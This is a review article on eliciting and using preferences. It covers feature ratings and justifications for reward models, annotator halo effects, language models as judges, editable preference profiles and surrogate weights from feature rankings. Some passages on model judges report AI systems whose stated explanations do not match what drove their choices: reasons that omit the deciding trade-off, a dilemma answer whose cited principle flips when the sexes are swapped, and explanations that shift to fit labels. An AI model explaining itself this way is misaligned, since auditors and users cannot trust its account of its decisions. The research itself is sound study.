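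*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) starts from the way people informally test models on their own tasks. In a survey of 51 mostly technical volunteers, 92% said they judged answers by correctness, 59% by clarity and 41% by how well the answer fitted their workflow. The paper then gives a protocol for comparing coding answers on seven features, including clarity, tone and the mental effort of reading the answer. The annotator takes the viewpoint of a described user, such as a beginner, and chooses A, B or a tie for each feature and then overall. Six graduate students each needed about an hour for 12 comparisons.

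The feature answers helped to explain a reversal that an overall score would have shown but not explained. Language models that followed the same protocol on behalf of a beginner preferred GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in only 3% of tasks, but in 77% after a program rewrote the prompts to suit the beginner. With the original prompts, the smaller model often won on clarity and tone when results were averaged over four user types. Itzhak and colleagues read the models' answers and found that GPT-5.1 tended to give concise solutions unless the prompt asked for more, while the smaller model wrote like a tutor.

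### Training on the answers

The simplest way to use feature ratings is to give the reward model a separate output, or head, for each feature. Training then minimises the squared error of the predictions:

Loss = Σₖ [rₖ(A) − yₖ(A)]²

Here yₖ(A) is the annotators' rating of answer A on feature k, and rₖ(A) is the predicted rating. To rank two answers, the developer still needs a weight for each head. Some systems let users set these weights.

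An auxiliary loss avoids this last step. The model keeps one overall score, and training adds the error on the features to the loss on the comparisons, much as Peng and colleagues did with their mixing parameter. The developer can discard the feature outputs after training, since their only purpose is to make the network represent accuracy or clarity.

A third option is to train a judging model that reads both answers, writes out reasons and then gives a verdict. The annotators' justifications serve as examples of the reasons it should write.

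Wang and colleagues compared several of these methods on the HelpSteer2 data, starting from the same language model each time. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better. The table gives the percentage of correct choices overall and in two of RewardBench's four categories.

| Training data | Overall | Hard chat questions | Reasoning |
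|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on five features, one head each | 92.4 | 85.5 | 95.1 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| Judging model, choices with justifications | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Judging model, choices only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |

Neither the extra features nor the written reasons improved the overall score. The 0.6-point gap between the first two rows could easily be chance, since each overall score has a standard error of about half a point. The written reasons lowered the judging model's overall score by 1.9 points. They helped on hard chat questions but hurt most on reasoning questions, which cover mathematics and code. The hard chat questions are also the most like the training data, so the judge may have learned something about ordinary conversation from the reasons that didn't carry over to checking a proof or a program.

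Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can infer why people prefer an answer better than it can learn the reasons from people's explanations. They warn that more data or more structured justifications could change the result. The benchmark, RewardBench, is another reason for caution. In the HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues consider it no longer suitable for strong reward models, partly because superficial differences in format reveal some of the correct answers.

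*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from using the HelpSteer3 justifications. A program breaks each justification into a checklist of separate points. During training, the judging model writes its own reasons and a verdict, and receives the product of two rewards, one for matching the checklist and one for a correct verdict. If a correct verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a model that matches half the points receives 0.5 when its verdict is right and 0 when it's wrong. This method consistently beat training on the verdict alone in an otherwise identical set-up. Without the reward for the verdict, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

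Wang and colleagues trained the judge to imitate human sentences on about 6,800 pairs. The later method used a much larger dataset and let the judge use its own words as long as it made the same points. We can't tell which of these changes explains the different results, but together the studies suggest that how reasons are used in training matters at least as much as having them.

Features can also help predict preferences when nobody asks people about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to their own past questions. One answer in each comparison drew on personal information about the participant. A language model looked at some of the choices and proposed features that might explain them, such as unwarranted assumptions about the user. A regression then learned from the choices how much weight to give each feature. On 291 comparisons with a clear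 preference, this method predicted new participants' choices 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the answers directly. Participants could leave notes explaining their choices, but none of the rival methods used them, so the study doesn't show whether stated reasons would have predicted choices better than inferred ones.

Preferences on each feature can also narrow down one annotator's weights, provided that the features conflict. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tried this with 80 MultiPref annotators. For each person, they took up to four choices in which one feature favoured A and another favoured B, and ruled out all weights that would have led to the opposite choice. For 78 of the 80 people, at least one set of weights fitted all the choices used. The remaining weights settled 110 later conflicts, which were only 2.3%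 of the later records. The annotator had an overall preference in 106 of these conflicts, and the prediction was wrong in 16 of them (15%, compared with 50% for guessing). Using up to eight choices per person settled fewer conflicts, because four people's choices then fitted no set of weights.

Developers could also discard any choice that the annotator's own stated reasons contradict. In MultiPref this would remove almost nothing. Pan and colleagues examined 2,707 choices in which the annotator's feature preferences all favoured one answer, apart from ties, and found only 16 where the annotator had chosen the other. The HelpSteer2 team instead filtered by comparing annotators. They kept the three closest judgements for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three were far apart, and then dropped another 22% whose average rounded to zero.

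### Feature ratings that follow the verdict

A contradiction rate of 0.6% could mean that annotators choose carefully and consistently. It could also come from the halo effect, in which someone who likes an answer rates it higher on everything. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes that psychologists have documented this effect in human ratings since at least 1920. If people decide first and then fill in the features to match, their reasons will never contradict their choices, so a filter for contradictions can't detect that they did this.

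Pan and colleagues found that people's judgements of individual features rarely went against their overall choice. In at least three quarters of 3,515 MultiPref choices, annotators did not favour the rejected answer on any feature. Pan and colleagues also analysed HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare two models on task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and safety, and then name an overall winner. In 83% of the 26,843 comparisons with a winner, people did not favour the loser on any feature.

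Some of this is to be expected, since a better model may well be better at everything. The more informative cases in HUMAINE are the 723 comparisons with a winner in which three features favoured one model and the fourth favoured the other. A person who cares mostly about the fourth feature should choose the model it favoured, and this happened 28 times. It happened in 14 of the 225 cases where the fourth feature was trust and safety (6%), and in 14 of the 498 where it was one of the others (3%). Either very few people have such one-sided priorities, or they adjust their feature ratings to fit the model they prefer.

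Other people's ratings predict an annotator's choice much less well than the annotator's own ratings do. When Pan and colleagues replaced each MultiPref annotator's feature preferences with the average of the other three people's, the share that contradicted the annotator's choice rose from 0.6% to 28.8%. The ratings of a single other person produced a similar gap, so averaging doesn't explain the rise. If "more truthful" were only a property of the text, who judged it should matter less. But this test can't separate the halo effect from honest differences, since two people may disagree about which answer is more truthful and choose accordingly. To separate them, we'd have to know whether annotators agree more about the features than about the overall choice.

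Few published studies make this comparison directly. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement on overall preferences was moderate before filtering, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. After filtering, it was 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings of the same answers. The filter had removed the pairs that people disagreed about most, which raises kappa almost automatically, so the higher figure may not mean that people agree more on overall preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators in HelpSteer2 favoured different answers in 24% of examples, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference.

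Itzhak and colleagues report much higher agreement, 94% with a kappa of 0.80, among the graduate students who used the seven-feature protocol. But these were easy cases. The students saw short comparisons selected for agreement between at least two model judges, and they judged for an imaginary user rather than for themselves. Agreement was lower on the few longer answers to personalised prompts.

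People don't fully agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them, and in 59% of those where their first preference had been slight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in PRISM had received ratings across the whole scale, and suggests that which feature dominates a judgement may depend on what is salient at the moment. An annotator who has to justify an unstable choice will still write something, and the reward model will treat it as a reason.

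To show that one feature affects the rating of another, an experiment has to change the first and hold the second constant. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo did this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They varied how assertively language models' answers were worded and found that annotators were more likely to miss factual errors in the assertive ones. A reward model with a separate head for accuracy, trained on such ratings, would learn the same mistake and give assertive answers accuracy scores that are too high.

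Similar experiments show that language models are vulnerable as well. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a language model rated the quality of business models. Adding a sentence saying a famous investor or entrepreneur backed the business shifted the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* has its judges assess one criterion at a time, as is commonly recommended. This should also help with people, for example if each feature goes to a different annotator, but it would multiply the number of times someone has to read each answer.

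### Reasons from model judges

Many developers now use language models as annotators, because a model can rate every feature and write a fluent justification at little cost. How closely their ratings match human ratings depends on the feature. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that model judges came closer to human ratings on features where people agreed with one another. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimated the reliability of model judges on HelpSteer2 features at 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness and complexity, but only 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence. Models also tend to mark too much as relevant. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people marked about 20% of a user's attributes as relevant to a given prompt, while model judges marked 40% to 60%.

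Asking a model annotator to give reasons has brought little benefit. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score answers under different instructions and trained a smaller model on the resulting preferences. The smaller model averaged 41.5 points across several benchmarks when the annotator scored pairs of answers without explanation, and 41.8 when the annotator also gave reasons. Combining reasons with detailed guidelines lowered the average to 40.3. The best result, 43.5, came from scoring each answer on its own without explanation.

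*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared critiques written by judging models with those of the HelpSteer3 annotators. The models often chose the correct answer but gave a flawed critique, which almost never happened when they solved mathematics problems. A judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing. However, the comparison shows only whether a model gives the same reasons as people. A model's critique could differ from the human one and still describe what led to its verdict, or match the human one and have no bearing on the verdict.

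A more direct check is whether a judge's own feature scores predict its verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the feature scores explained 74% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, both now old models. A low figure means that chance or something outside the listed features influenced the verdict. A high figure is harder to interpret, because a judge that copied its verdict into every feature score would reach 100%.

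Pan and colleagues found signs of both problems in newer models. They gave GPT-6.1-sol pairs of answers where each was better on some criterion, without specifying how to weigh the criteria. It picked a winner in 176 of 400 cases, and its own feature scores showed the conflict every time. In 119 of the 176, the output didn't identify the trade-off that decided the choice. An auditor reading these outputs could see how the answers compared on each feature but not why one had won. When the instructions were not to pick a winner if the criteria conflicted, it picked none.

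The second problem appeared with real answers from MultiPref. Pan and colleagues selected 23 pairs on which four people had all reported the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They showed each pair in both orders to four reasoning models, again with the instruction not to name a winner if the features conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol named one in 16 of 45 valid cases, and the other three did so in more than half of theirs. Each time, the model had followed the instruction, because its own feature scores showed no conflict, unlike the judgments of all four people. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but the models may simply have assessed the features differently.

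Researchers can test whether a stated reason matches what moved a decision by changing part of the input and seeing whether the decision changes. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) used this method on question answering to check whether a model's explanations mention the concepts that most affect its answers, and found several patterns in which they didn't. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic. It found that explanations generally helped other models predict what the explaining model would do in a changed situation, though they were badly misleading in about 7% of cases for frontier models and 15% for small ones. In one failure, GPT-5.2 had to either let four men die or steer into four women. It didn't steer, and cited a principle against taking active measures, but when the sexes were swapped, it steered into the men. Neither study looked at judging models, so these percentages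 may not apply to them.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models judge two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by an older program. They kept the summaries the same but showed them with no labels, with the correct sources, with the sources swapped, or with an impressive but meaningless badge. A judge that relies on the texts should give the same ranking and reasons every time, but the explanations often shifted to fit the label. Tapwal and colleagues reduced this markedly by having the judge first write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the document. The judge then had to score the summaries from these fixed notes before naming a winner.

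## Showing people the inferred reasons and letting them correct these

A system can show a person the reasons it infers for their choice and let them correct these, instead of asking them to explain the choice. After the passenger picks trajectory A, the car's screen might read "You care about distance to other cars", with buttons to confirm, remove or change the statement. The passenger only has to recognise a reason, which may be easier than producing one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Co-Authoring the Self* for AI-written summaries of a person's taste in films, since people often struggle to put their preferences into words. However, people may accept whatever reasons the system shows them.

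Allen, Moussa and Liu (2019) built an early version of this in *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models*. The user picks the car they prefer from each pair, and the program learns an order of importance for the features. It compares two cars on the most important feature and goes on to the next only if they tie. In their example, the user looks at the learned order and says that buying price should rank above the number of people the car can seat. The program treats such corrections as hard constraints, so later choices can't overturn them.

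This can lead to a wrong prediction even if the user's correction is right. Suppose the user once chose a five-seat car over a slightly cheaper two-seater. With price at the top of the list, the program would predict that the user chose the two-seater. A weighted sum could fit both the choice and the correction, because the two prices were close. Allen and colleagues had not yet tested their program with users.

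### How a language model finds the features

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let corrections and choices compete. They also don't need an engineer to write the list of features. A language model, Qwen3-32B, proposes one for a whole domain, such as films or wines, in four steps:

1. The model reads 100 pairs of options and writes five reasons why someone might prefer each option. It has to word every reason as a general taste, such as "Drawn to slow-building atmospheric tension".
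2. It merges these 1,000 reasons into about 50 themes and condenses the themes into named features, with a description of the low and high end of each. Wojtowicz and colleagues used 10 features for films and moral dilemmas, and 15 for wines and language-model answers.
3. It judges which of two options has more of a feature, with about 30 such judgements per option. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these verdicts into a score for each option on each feature.
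4. A second network converts the text of each option into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. For each feature, ridge regression finds the direction in this space that best reproduces the scores.

The system measures a feature in any option by taking the dot product of the option's embedding and the feature's direction. It then uses a weighted sum of these measurements, as in the driving study. The features for films include emotional depth, action intensity and humour, and those for dilemmas include moral integrity, privacy and financial prudence.

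The ten film features capture 14.6% of the variation between embeddings, and the 15 features for language-model answers capture only 6.2%. This may not be a problem, because much of the variation may be unrelated to preferences. It would be more serious if a feature's name did not match its direction in the embedding space. For example, people confirm or reject the words "emotional depth", but the system adjusts the weight of a direction that may only roughly match those words.

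### How the edits change the weights

After each choice, the system shows statements about the three features on which the two options differ most, with each difference measured relative to the largest one found for that feature. For films, the statements have five levels: "prefer to skip", "aren't into", "are indifferent to", "like" and "love". The suggested level depends only on the current pair and the person's choice. Someone who picks a film with far more action than the other one sees "You love action intensity", even if they chose quiet dramas in the previous ten questions.

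Wojtowicz and colleagues tried two ways of editing. In one, people could only confirm or remove each statement. In the other, they could change it to any of the five levels. Each level stands for a number, and a removed statement counts as zero. The system averages these numbers for each feature and rescales the averages to the overall size of the weights it would learn from the choices alone. This gives pₖ, the weight that the feedback suggests for feature k. The final weights w are those that minimise

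−Σₜ ln P(choice t | w) + (λ/2) Σₖ wₖ² + (μ/2) Σₖ (wₖ − pₖ)²

The sum over t is the usual loss on the comparisons. The λ penalty pulls every weight towards zero, so that a handful of choices can't produce extreme weights. The μ penalty pulls each weight towards the value from the feedback. The feedback has no influence when μ = 0 and outweighs the choices when μ is very high.

For example, suppose a person chooses once, picking a film with 1 unit more action than the other, and then removes the statement about action, so p is 0. With λ = 0.01, the choice alone would give action a weight of 3.4. Removing the statement lowers the weight to 1.6 if μ is 0.1, and to 0.2 if μ is 2. Unlike a hard constraint, this lets the weight rise again if the person keeps choosing action films.

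A person who confirms every statement gives the system no new information, because it could have worked out those statements from the person's choices. Treating the confirmations as more evidence would count the same choices twice. New information comes from the statements that people remove or change.

### Dilemmas and films

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two pre-registered experiments, which means they recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Everyone made 20 choices. One group saw no statements, a second could confirm or remove them, and a third could change their level. To measure accuracy, the researchers left out one of a person's choices, fitted the weights to the rest and predicted the missing choice.

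In the group that saw no statements, the named features predicted choices better than ten random directions in the embedding space, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films, or about one and a half more correct predictions out of 20. The reported p-values imply that the 95% intervals start no lower than about 3.9 and 3.3 points. But random directions are a weak baseline, since ten of them capture only about 0.24% of the variation on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried the ten directions that capture the most variation, which have no names. The named features did better than these on dilemmas and about equally well on films. For films, then, naming the features made the model editable without reducing accuracy, but it didn't improve on a standard statistical method.

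In the other two groups, both models used the named features, but only one used the feedback. The table shows how much the feedback added. The intervals are approximate and derived from the reported effect sizes. The "live settings" are the values of λ and μ that the system used during the experiment, while the main results use values tuned on other participants. The last column shows how strongly people preferred the profile that included their feedback, on a six-point scale where zero means no preference on average.

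| | Gain in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Gain at live settings | Preference for the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, confirm or remove | +4.5 | 2.6 to 6.4 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change the level | +2.3 | 0.1 to 4.5 | +1.1 | +0.64 |
| Films, confirm or remove | −0.7 | −2.1 to 0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07 |
| Films, change the level | +2.6 | 0.8 to 4.4 | +0.5 | +1.37 |

Changing the level helped in both domains. Confirming or removing had the largest effect on dilemmas, although the gap between the two modes there could be chance, and it didn't help on films. The limits of removal don't explain this difference between the domains, because they apply to both. For example, someone who loves action films but has just picked a quiet one sees "You aren't into action intensity" and can only replace it with indifference. The difference also didn't appear with simulated participants, for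 whom changing the level worked better on dilemmas and the two modes worked equally well on films.

At the live settings, only confirming or removing statements about dilemmas produced a statistically significant gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot with about 50 people to tune μ for each new domain. The feedback helped most after the first few choices and less as choices accumulated.

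Part of the gain may come from the added penalty rather than from people's edits. On dilemmas, tuning mostly selected λ = 0.001, which hardly restrains ten weights fitted to 19 choices. If the model without feedback used the same value, as the description suggests, almost any further penalty might have improved on it. One could test this by computing p as if everyone had confirmed every statement, which requires no feedback, and seeing how much the real edits add. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't report this comparison. They also don't state whether p leaves out the feedback on the choice being predicted. If p includes it, the model has partial information about the answer, because the statements follow from the choice. They have released their data and code, so others could check both points.

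### A profile people like

People in all four groups preferred the profile that included their feedback, and they also rated its predictions as more accurate. On films, however, the group that could only confirm or remove statements clearly preferred this profile even though the feedback hadn't improved accuracy. At the live settings, which produced the profiles people actually judged, feedback made almost no difference to accuracy in either film group, yet the preference for the profile with feedback was about twice as strong as on dilemmas.

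A profile could be right about tastes that 20 film choices don't test. But people may also have liked it because it repeated statements they had confirmed a few minutes earlier, so their approval is not good evidence that the system has learned their preferences.

Users of deployed recommendation systems do reject some of the interests inferred about them. Meta lets Instagram and Facebook users inspect and edit a list of interests that it infers from their activity. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) report in *CLEAR* that 393 users rated about 88.5% of 7,261 displayed interests as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without being interested in it. The system couldn't have learned this from viewing records alone, so the corrections gave it new information. But nobody was shown another user's interests for comparison, so we don't know how many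 of those they would have accepted.

In Meta's system, a user's explicit edit overrides later inferences until the user changes it. Recommendations that matched interests people had added themselves received more likes than other recommendations (11.55% against 9.90%), but people skipped them slightly more often and spent 10% less time on them. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposes basing recommendations solely on a written summary that the user can correct.

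When editing is optional, few people do it. Sun and colleagues offered editable summaries to 1,775 active users of the film site MovieLens for eight weeks, and 216 of them made at least one edit. The edits didn't affect the site's recommendations, so people had little reason to make them, and those who left their summaries alone didn't necessarily agree with them.

Edits can also make a system worse. In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007), ten students collected news on two topics. For one topic, they could add and remove keywords in the profile the system had inferred, and the list of articles changed immediately. With this version, 75% of the items they collected were relevant, compared with 87% when they couldn't see or edit the profile. Removing a word seemed to do about four times as much harm as adding one, but this estimate depends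 heavily on one student who removed 15 words. Students may also have edited more because their lists were poor. They rated the editable version slightly higher, but the difference wasn't significant.

Ahn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which edits improved bad profiles and harmed good ones. Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky (2007) also concluded in *NewsMe* that people should edit such profiles with caution. In the students' system, a removed keyword stopped counting altogether, whereas a low μ would let a person's reading history outweigh a bad edit.

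### Recognition or suggestion

The gains in accuracy on dilemmas don't necessarily show that people recognised their real reasons, because the statements they read may have influenced their choices. Participants made the predicted choices in the same session, with statements appearing after each one. Someone who has just read "You value privacy" may favour privacy in the next dilemma. Their choices would then fit the feedback better, raising accuracy even if they hadn't cared about privacy before.

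Wojtowicz and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so their data could be used to partly test whether seeing the statements influenced later choices. If it did, people who saw the statements should have chosen more consistently, and a model that ignores the feedback should predict their choices better than it predicts the choices of the group that saw none. They don't report this test, or how often people confirmed, removed or changed a statement.

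Neither experiment included deliberately false statements, so the results can't show whether people recognised their reasons or just accepted the suggestions. People sometimes defend a choice they never made, an effect called choice blindness, so they might well confirm a false reason for a choice they did make. An experiment could reverse some of the suggested levels and count how many people correct them. It could also ask another group to set the levels without suggestions, then test which group's answers better predict choices made a week later, with no statements on the screen.

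## Deciding from a ranking or rough bounds on the weights

Someone who changes "You like action intensity" to "You love action intensity" has to judge how strong the taste is. Decision analysts often ask people only to rank the features by importance, and then work out which options that ranking supports.

### How analysts ask for the order

Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, give several reasons for not asking for numbers. People find it easier to express value judgements in words, and the numbers they give depend on how the analyst asks. Some don't want to reveal exact trade-offs in public. A committee may agree that safety matters more than cost but not on how much more. There may also be no exact numbers to find. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, quote a well-known textbook's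 warning that "the precision of numbers is illusory".

Giving every feature the same weight would be easier still, but it can lead to the wrong choice. In *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979), a buyer has eight cars to choose from and weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for four features. Four of the cars drop out because another car is better on every feature. Of the rest, car 3 scores highest with the buyer's own weights (78.7, against 65.1 for car 2), but car 2 scores highest with equal weights. The weights matter here because the remaining cars have different strengths.

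Stillwell and Edwards also report an unpublished simulation by David Seaver with 1,000 options and five features. Total values under equal weights correlated at 0.75 with those under the true weights across all the options, but at only 0.51 across the 100 that survived the same kind of screening. Weights with the right order but the wrong sizes still gave a correlation of 0.96 on those 100, so most of the useful information was in the order.

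Swing weighting, the method the Government Analysis Function prescribes, is a way of asking for this order. Suppose a buyer is comparing a list of cars by price, comfort and boot space. The analyst asks the buyer to imagine a car with the highest price on the list, £30,000, as well as the worst comfort and the smallest boot. The buyer may improve one feature to the best level on the list, and chooses to cut the price to £18,000. The analyst then asks which of the other two the buyer would improve next, and the buyer says comfort. Each feature is scored from 0 for its worst level to 1 for its best, so moving a feature from worst to best adds exactly its weight to the car's value. The order in which the buyer picks the features is therefore the order of their weights for this list of cars.

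In the full procedure, SMARTS, the buyer then rates the swings. If price gets 100 points, comfort might get 60 and boot space 30. Dividing each rating by the total of 190 gives weights of 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. In a shorter version, SMARTER, the buyer only ranks the swings, and a formula converts the ranking into weights.

### The weights that an order allows

The buyer's answers mean that w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0, where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights of price, comfort and boot space. The weights also add up to 1. The weights that meet these conditions form a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). It covers one sixth of all the possible weights because three features can be ranked in six orders.

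Suppose the buyer has narrowed the list to two cars. Car X is cheap but otherwise poor, scoring 0.9 for price, 0.2 for comfort and 0.2 for boot space. Car Y scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 respectively. At each corner, a car's value is the average of its scores on the features with nonzero weight.

| Weights (price, comfort, boot) | Value of X | Value of Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.900 | 0.500 | +0.400 |
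| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.550 | 0.650 | −0.100 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.433 | 0.667 | −0.233 |

Any other allowed weights are a mixture of the three corners, and X's lead is the same mixture of the three numbers in the last column. So the lead always lies between −0.233 and +0.400. A ranking of n features has only n corners, so even with 15 features there are only 15 to check.

The order of the weights isn't enough to decide between X and Y. X is better if price has a weight above 0.6, and Y is better if that weight is below about 0.579. Between those values, the answer depends on how the remaining weight is divided between comfort and boot space.

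### Turning the order into numbers

An analyst who wants a single answer can replace the unknown weights with surrogate weights, calculated from the ranking with a formula. In the table, n is the number of features and i is a feature's position in the ranking. For every formula except the centroid, whose weights already add up to 1, each weight has to be divided by the total of that formula's weights.

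| Method | Formula for position i | Weights | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n) | 0.611, 0.278, 0.111 | 0.628 | 0.606 |
| Rank-sum | n + 1 − i | 0.500, 0.333, 0.167 | 0.550 | 0.633 |
| Rank-reciprocal | 1/i | 0.545, 0.273, 0.182 | 0.582 | 0.618 |
| Sum-reciprocal | 1/i + (n + 1 − i)/n | 0.522, 0.304, 0.174 | 0.565 | 0.626 |
| Equal-ratio | 0.716 to the power i − 1 | 0.449, 0.321, 0.230 | 0.514 | 0.642 |

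X wins with centroid weights, and Y wins with the other four sets of weights. Centroid weights are the average of the triangle's corners, and the corner where only price counts raises the weight of price above 0.6. Rank-sum weights fall in equal steps. Sum-reciprocal weights, which Danielson and Ekenberg proposed in earlier work, combine the rank-sum and rank-reciprocal formulas. With equal-ratio weights, each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before, here 71.6%.

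Ties also affect the centroid oddly. In *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information*, Sarabando and Dias describe a rule that removes the corners where tied weights differ. If the buyer says that comfort and boot space matter equally, only (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) remain, and their average is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). The weight of price rises from 0.61 to 0.67, although the buyer has said nothing new about price.

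### Why the comparisons disagree

Barron and Barrett (1996) compared the formulas in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* and found the centroid the most accurate. Simulations of this kind, as Danielson and Ekenberg describe them, have four steps:

1. Draw a random set of true weights and note their order.
2. Draw random scores for the options.
3. Find the best option under the true weights and under each formula's surrogate weights.
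4. Count a hit for each formula that picks the same option as the true weights.

The hit rate is the share of random problems in which a formula scores a hit. Sarabando and Dias ran 5,000 problems for each combination of number of features (5 to 15) and number of options (5 to 50). The centroid's average hit rate was 81%. The truly best option was among the centroid's top two in about 90% of cases.

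Tests on real weights give a different result. In *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, Burk and Nehring (2023) tested how closely eight formulas reproduced a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited from people. Sum-reciprocal weights came closest on all four measures. Equal-ratio weights with a ratio of 0.716 did just as well on three, and rank-sum weights were generally next. The centroid did relatively poorly.

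The disagreement comes from the first step of the simulations. Barron and Barrett, like Sarabando and Dias, assumed that all the weights allowed by the ranking are equally likely. The average of those weights is the centroid. Since an option's value is a weighted sum, its expected value over all those weights equals its value at the centroid. Using the centroid therefore always selects the option with the highest expected value in such a simulation, whatever real people's weights look like.

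This assumption suits someone who divides a fixed number of points among the features. In SMARTS, people usually rate each swing separately, and the analyst then divides each rating by the total. Suppose the first swing gets 100 points and the other two get random ratings between 0 and 100. On average, the higher of the two is 67 and the lower is 33, so the three averages are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, as rank-sum weights are. Roberts and Goodwin (2002), in *Weight approximations in multi-attribute decision models*, therefore concluded that the centroid is a good substitute for point allocation but not for separate ratings.

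Lakmayer and Danielson (2025), in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, calculated the average true weights from a million random draws. The averages were 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 with a fixed total, and 0.52, 0.32 and 0.15 with separate ratings. X scores higher with the first set of weights and Y with the second. For the same cars and the same ranking, X is the better car for our buyer in 51% of cases if we assume a fixed total, but in only 24% if we assume separate ratings.

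The same change reverses the order of the formulas in their simulations. The table gives hit rates in percent for problems with as many options as features.

| Features | How the true weights arise | Centroid | Rank-sum | Sum-reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fixed total | 90.3 | 88.3 | 89.3 |
| 3 | Separate ratings | 87.3 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| 9 | Fixed total | 83.7 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| 9 | Separate ratings | 76.2 | 87.3 | 83.0 |

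The choice of formula hardly matters with three features, but with nine, the wrong one does 8 to 11 percentage points worse. Sum-reciprocal weights are never the best in this table but never far behind, so they are a sensible choice when nobody knows how people arrive at their weights.

Danielson has an interest in this conclusion as one of the inventors of the sum-reciprocal formula, so it helps that Burk and Nehring reached a similar one with other people's weights. But their test measures only the distance between two sets of weights, and a formula can come close to the true weights and still pick the wrong option, or miss them and pick the right one. Elicited weights also depend partly on how they were elicited. If most of the analysts had people rate swings separately, we would expect the results to resemble rank-sum weights more than centroid weights, even if people's underlying preferences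 had no such pattern. The comparison is still the right one for an analyst who wants to replace that kind of rating.

On this evidence, Y is the better recommendation for our buyer. X leads only under the one formula that did poorly with real weights, and by just 0.022.

### Adding rough strengths

A ranking doesn't show whether the buyer finds price slightly or much more important than comfort. Danielson and Ekenberg let people say that a feature is "slightly more important", "more important" or "much more important" than the next, which places the next feature one, two or three steps lower on a scale. The sum-reciprocal formula then uses a feature's position on this scale instead of its rank.

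Suppose price is much more important than comfort, and comfort is slightly more important than boot space. Their positions are 1, 4 and 5, and their weights are 0.66, 0.21 and 0.13, which favours X. If price is instead slightly more important than comfort, and comfort much more important than boot space, the positions are 1, 2 and 5, and the weights are 0.54, 0.35 and 0.11, which favours Y. In Danielson and Ekenberg's simulations, which gave equal emphasis to the two assumptions about true weights, adding strengths raised the average hit rate of the sum-reciprocal formula from 82.8% to 86.9%. The gain depends on people using the phrases consistently. Someone who says "much more important" whenever they feel confident about the order would get misleading weights from the formula.

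*Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (Danielson, 2023) reports that a recent review also found this method best for answers on such a verbal scale. The literature has no generally recommended formula for a plain ranking.

### When the answers contain errors

Most of these simulations assume that people rank the features correctly. In *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, Jia, Fischer and Dyer (1998) added random errors to simulated judgements and compared weights based on a ranking with weights based on numerical ratios. The ratio weights led to better decisions when their errors were small or moderate, and to equally good decisions when their errors were large. Both methods did much better than equal weights. Jia and colleagues conclude that asking for ratios is usually worth the extra time and effort.

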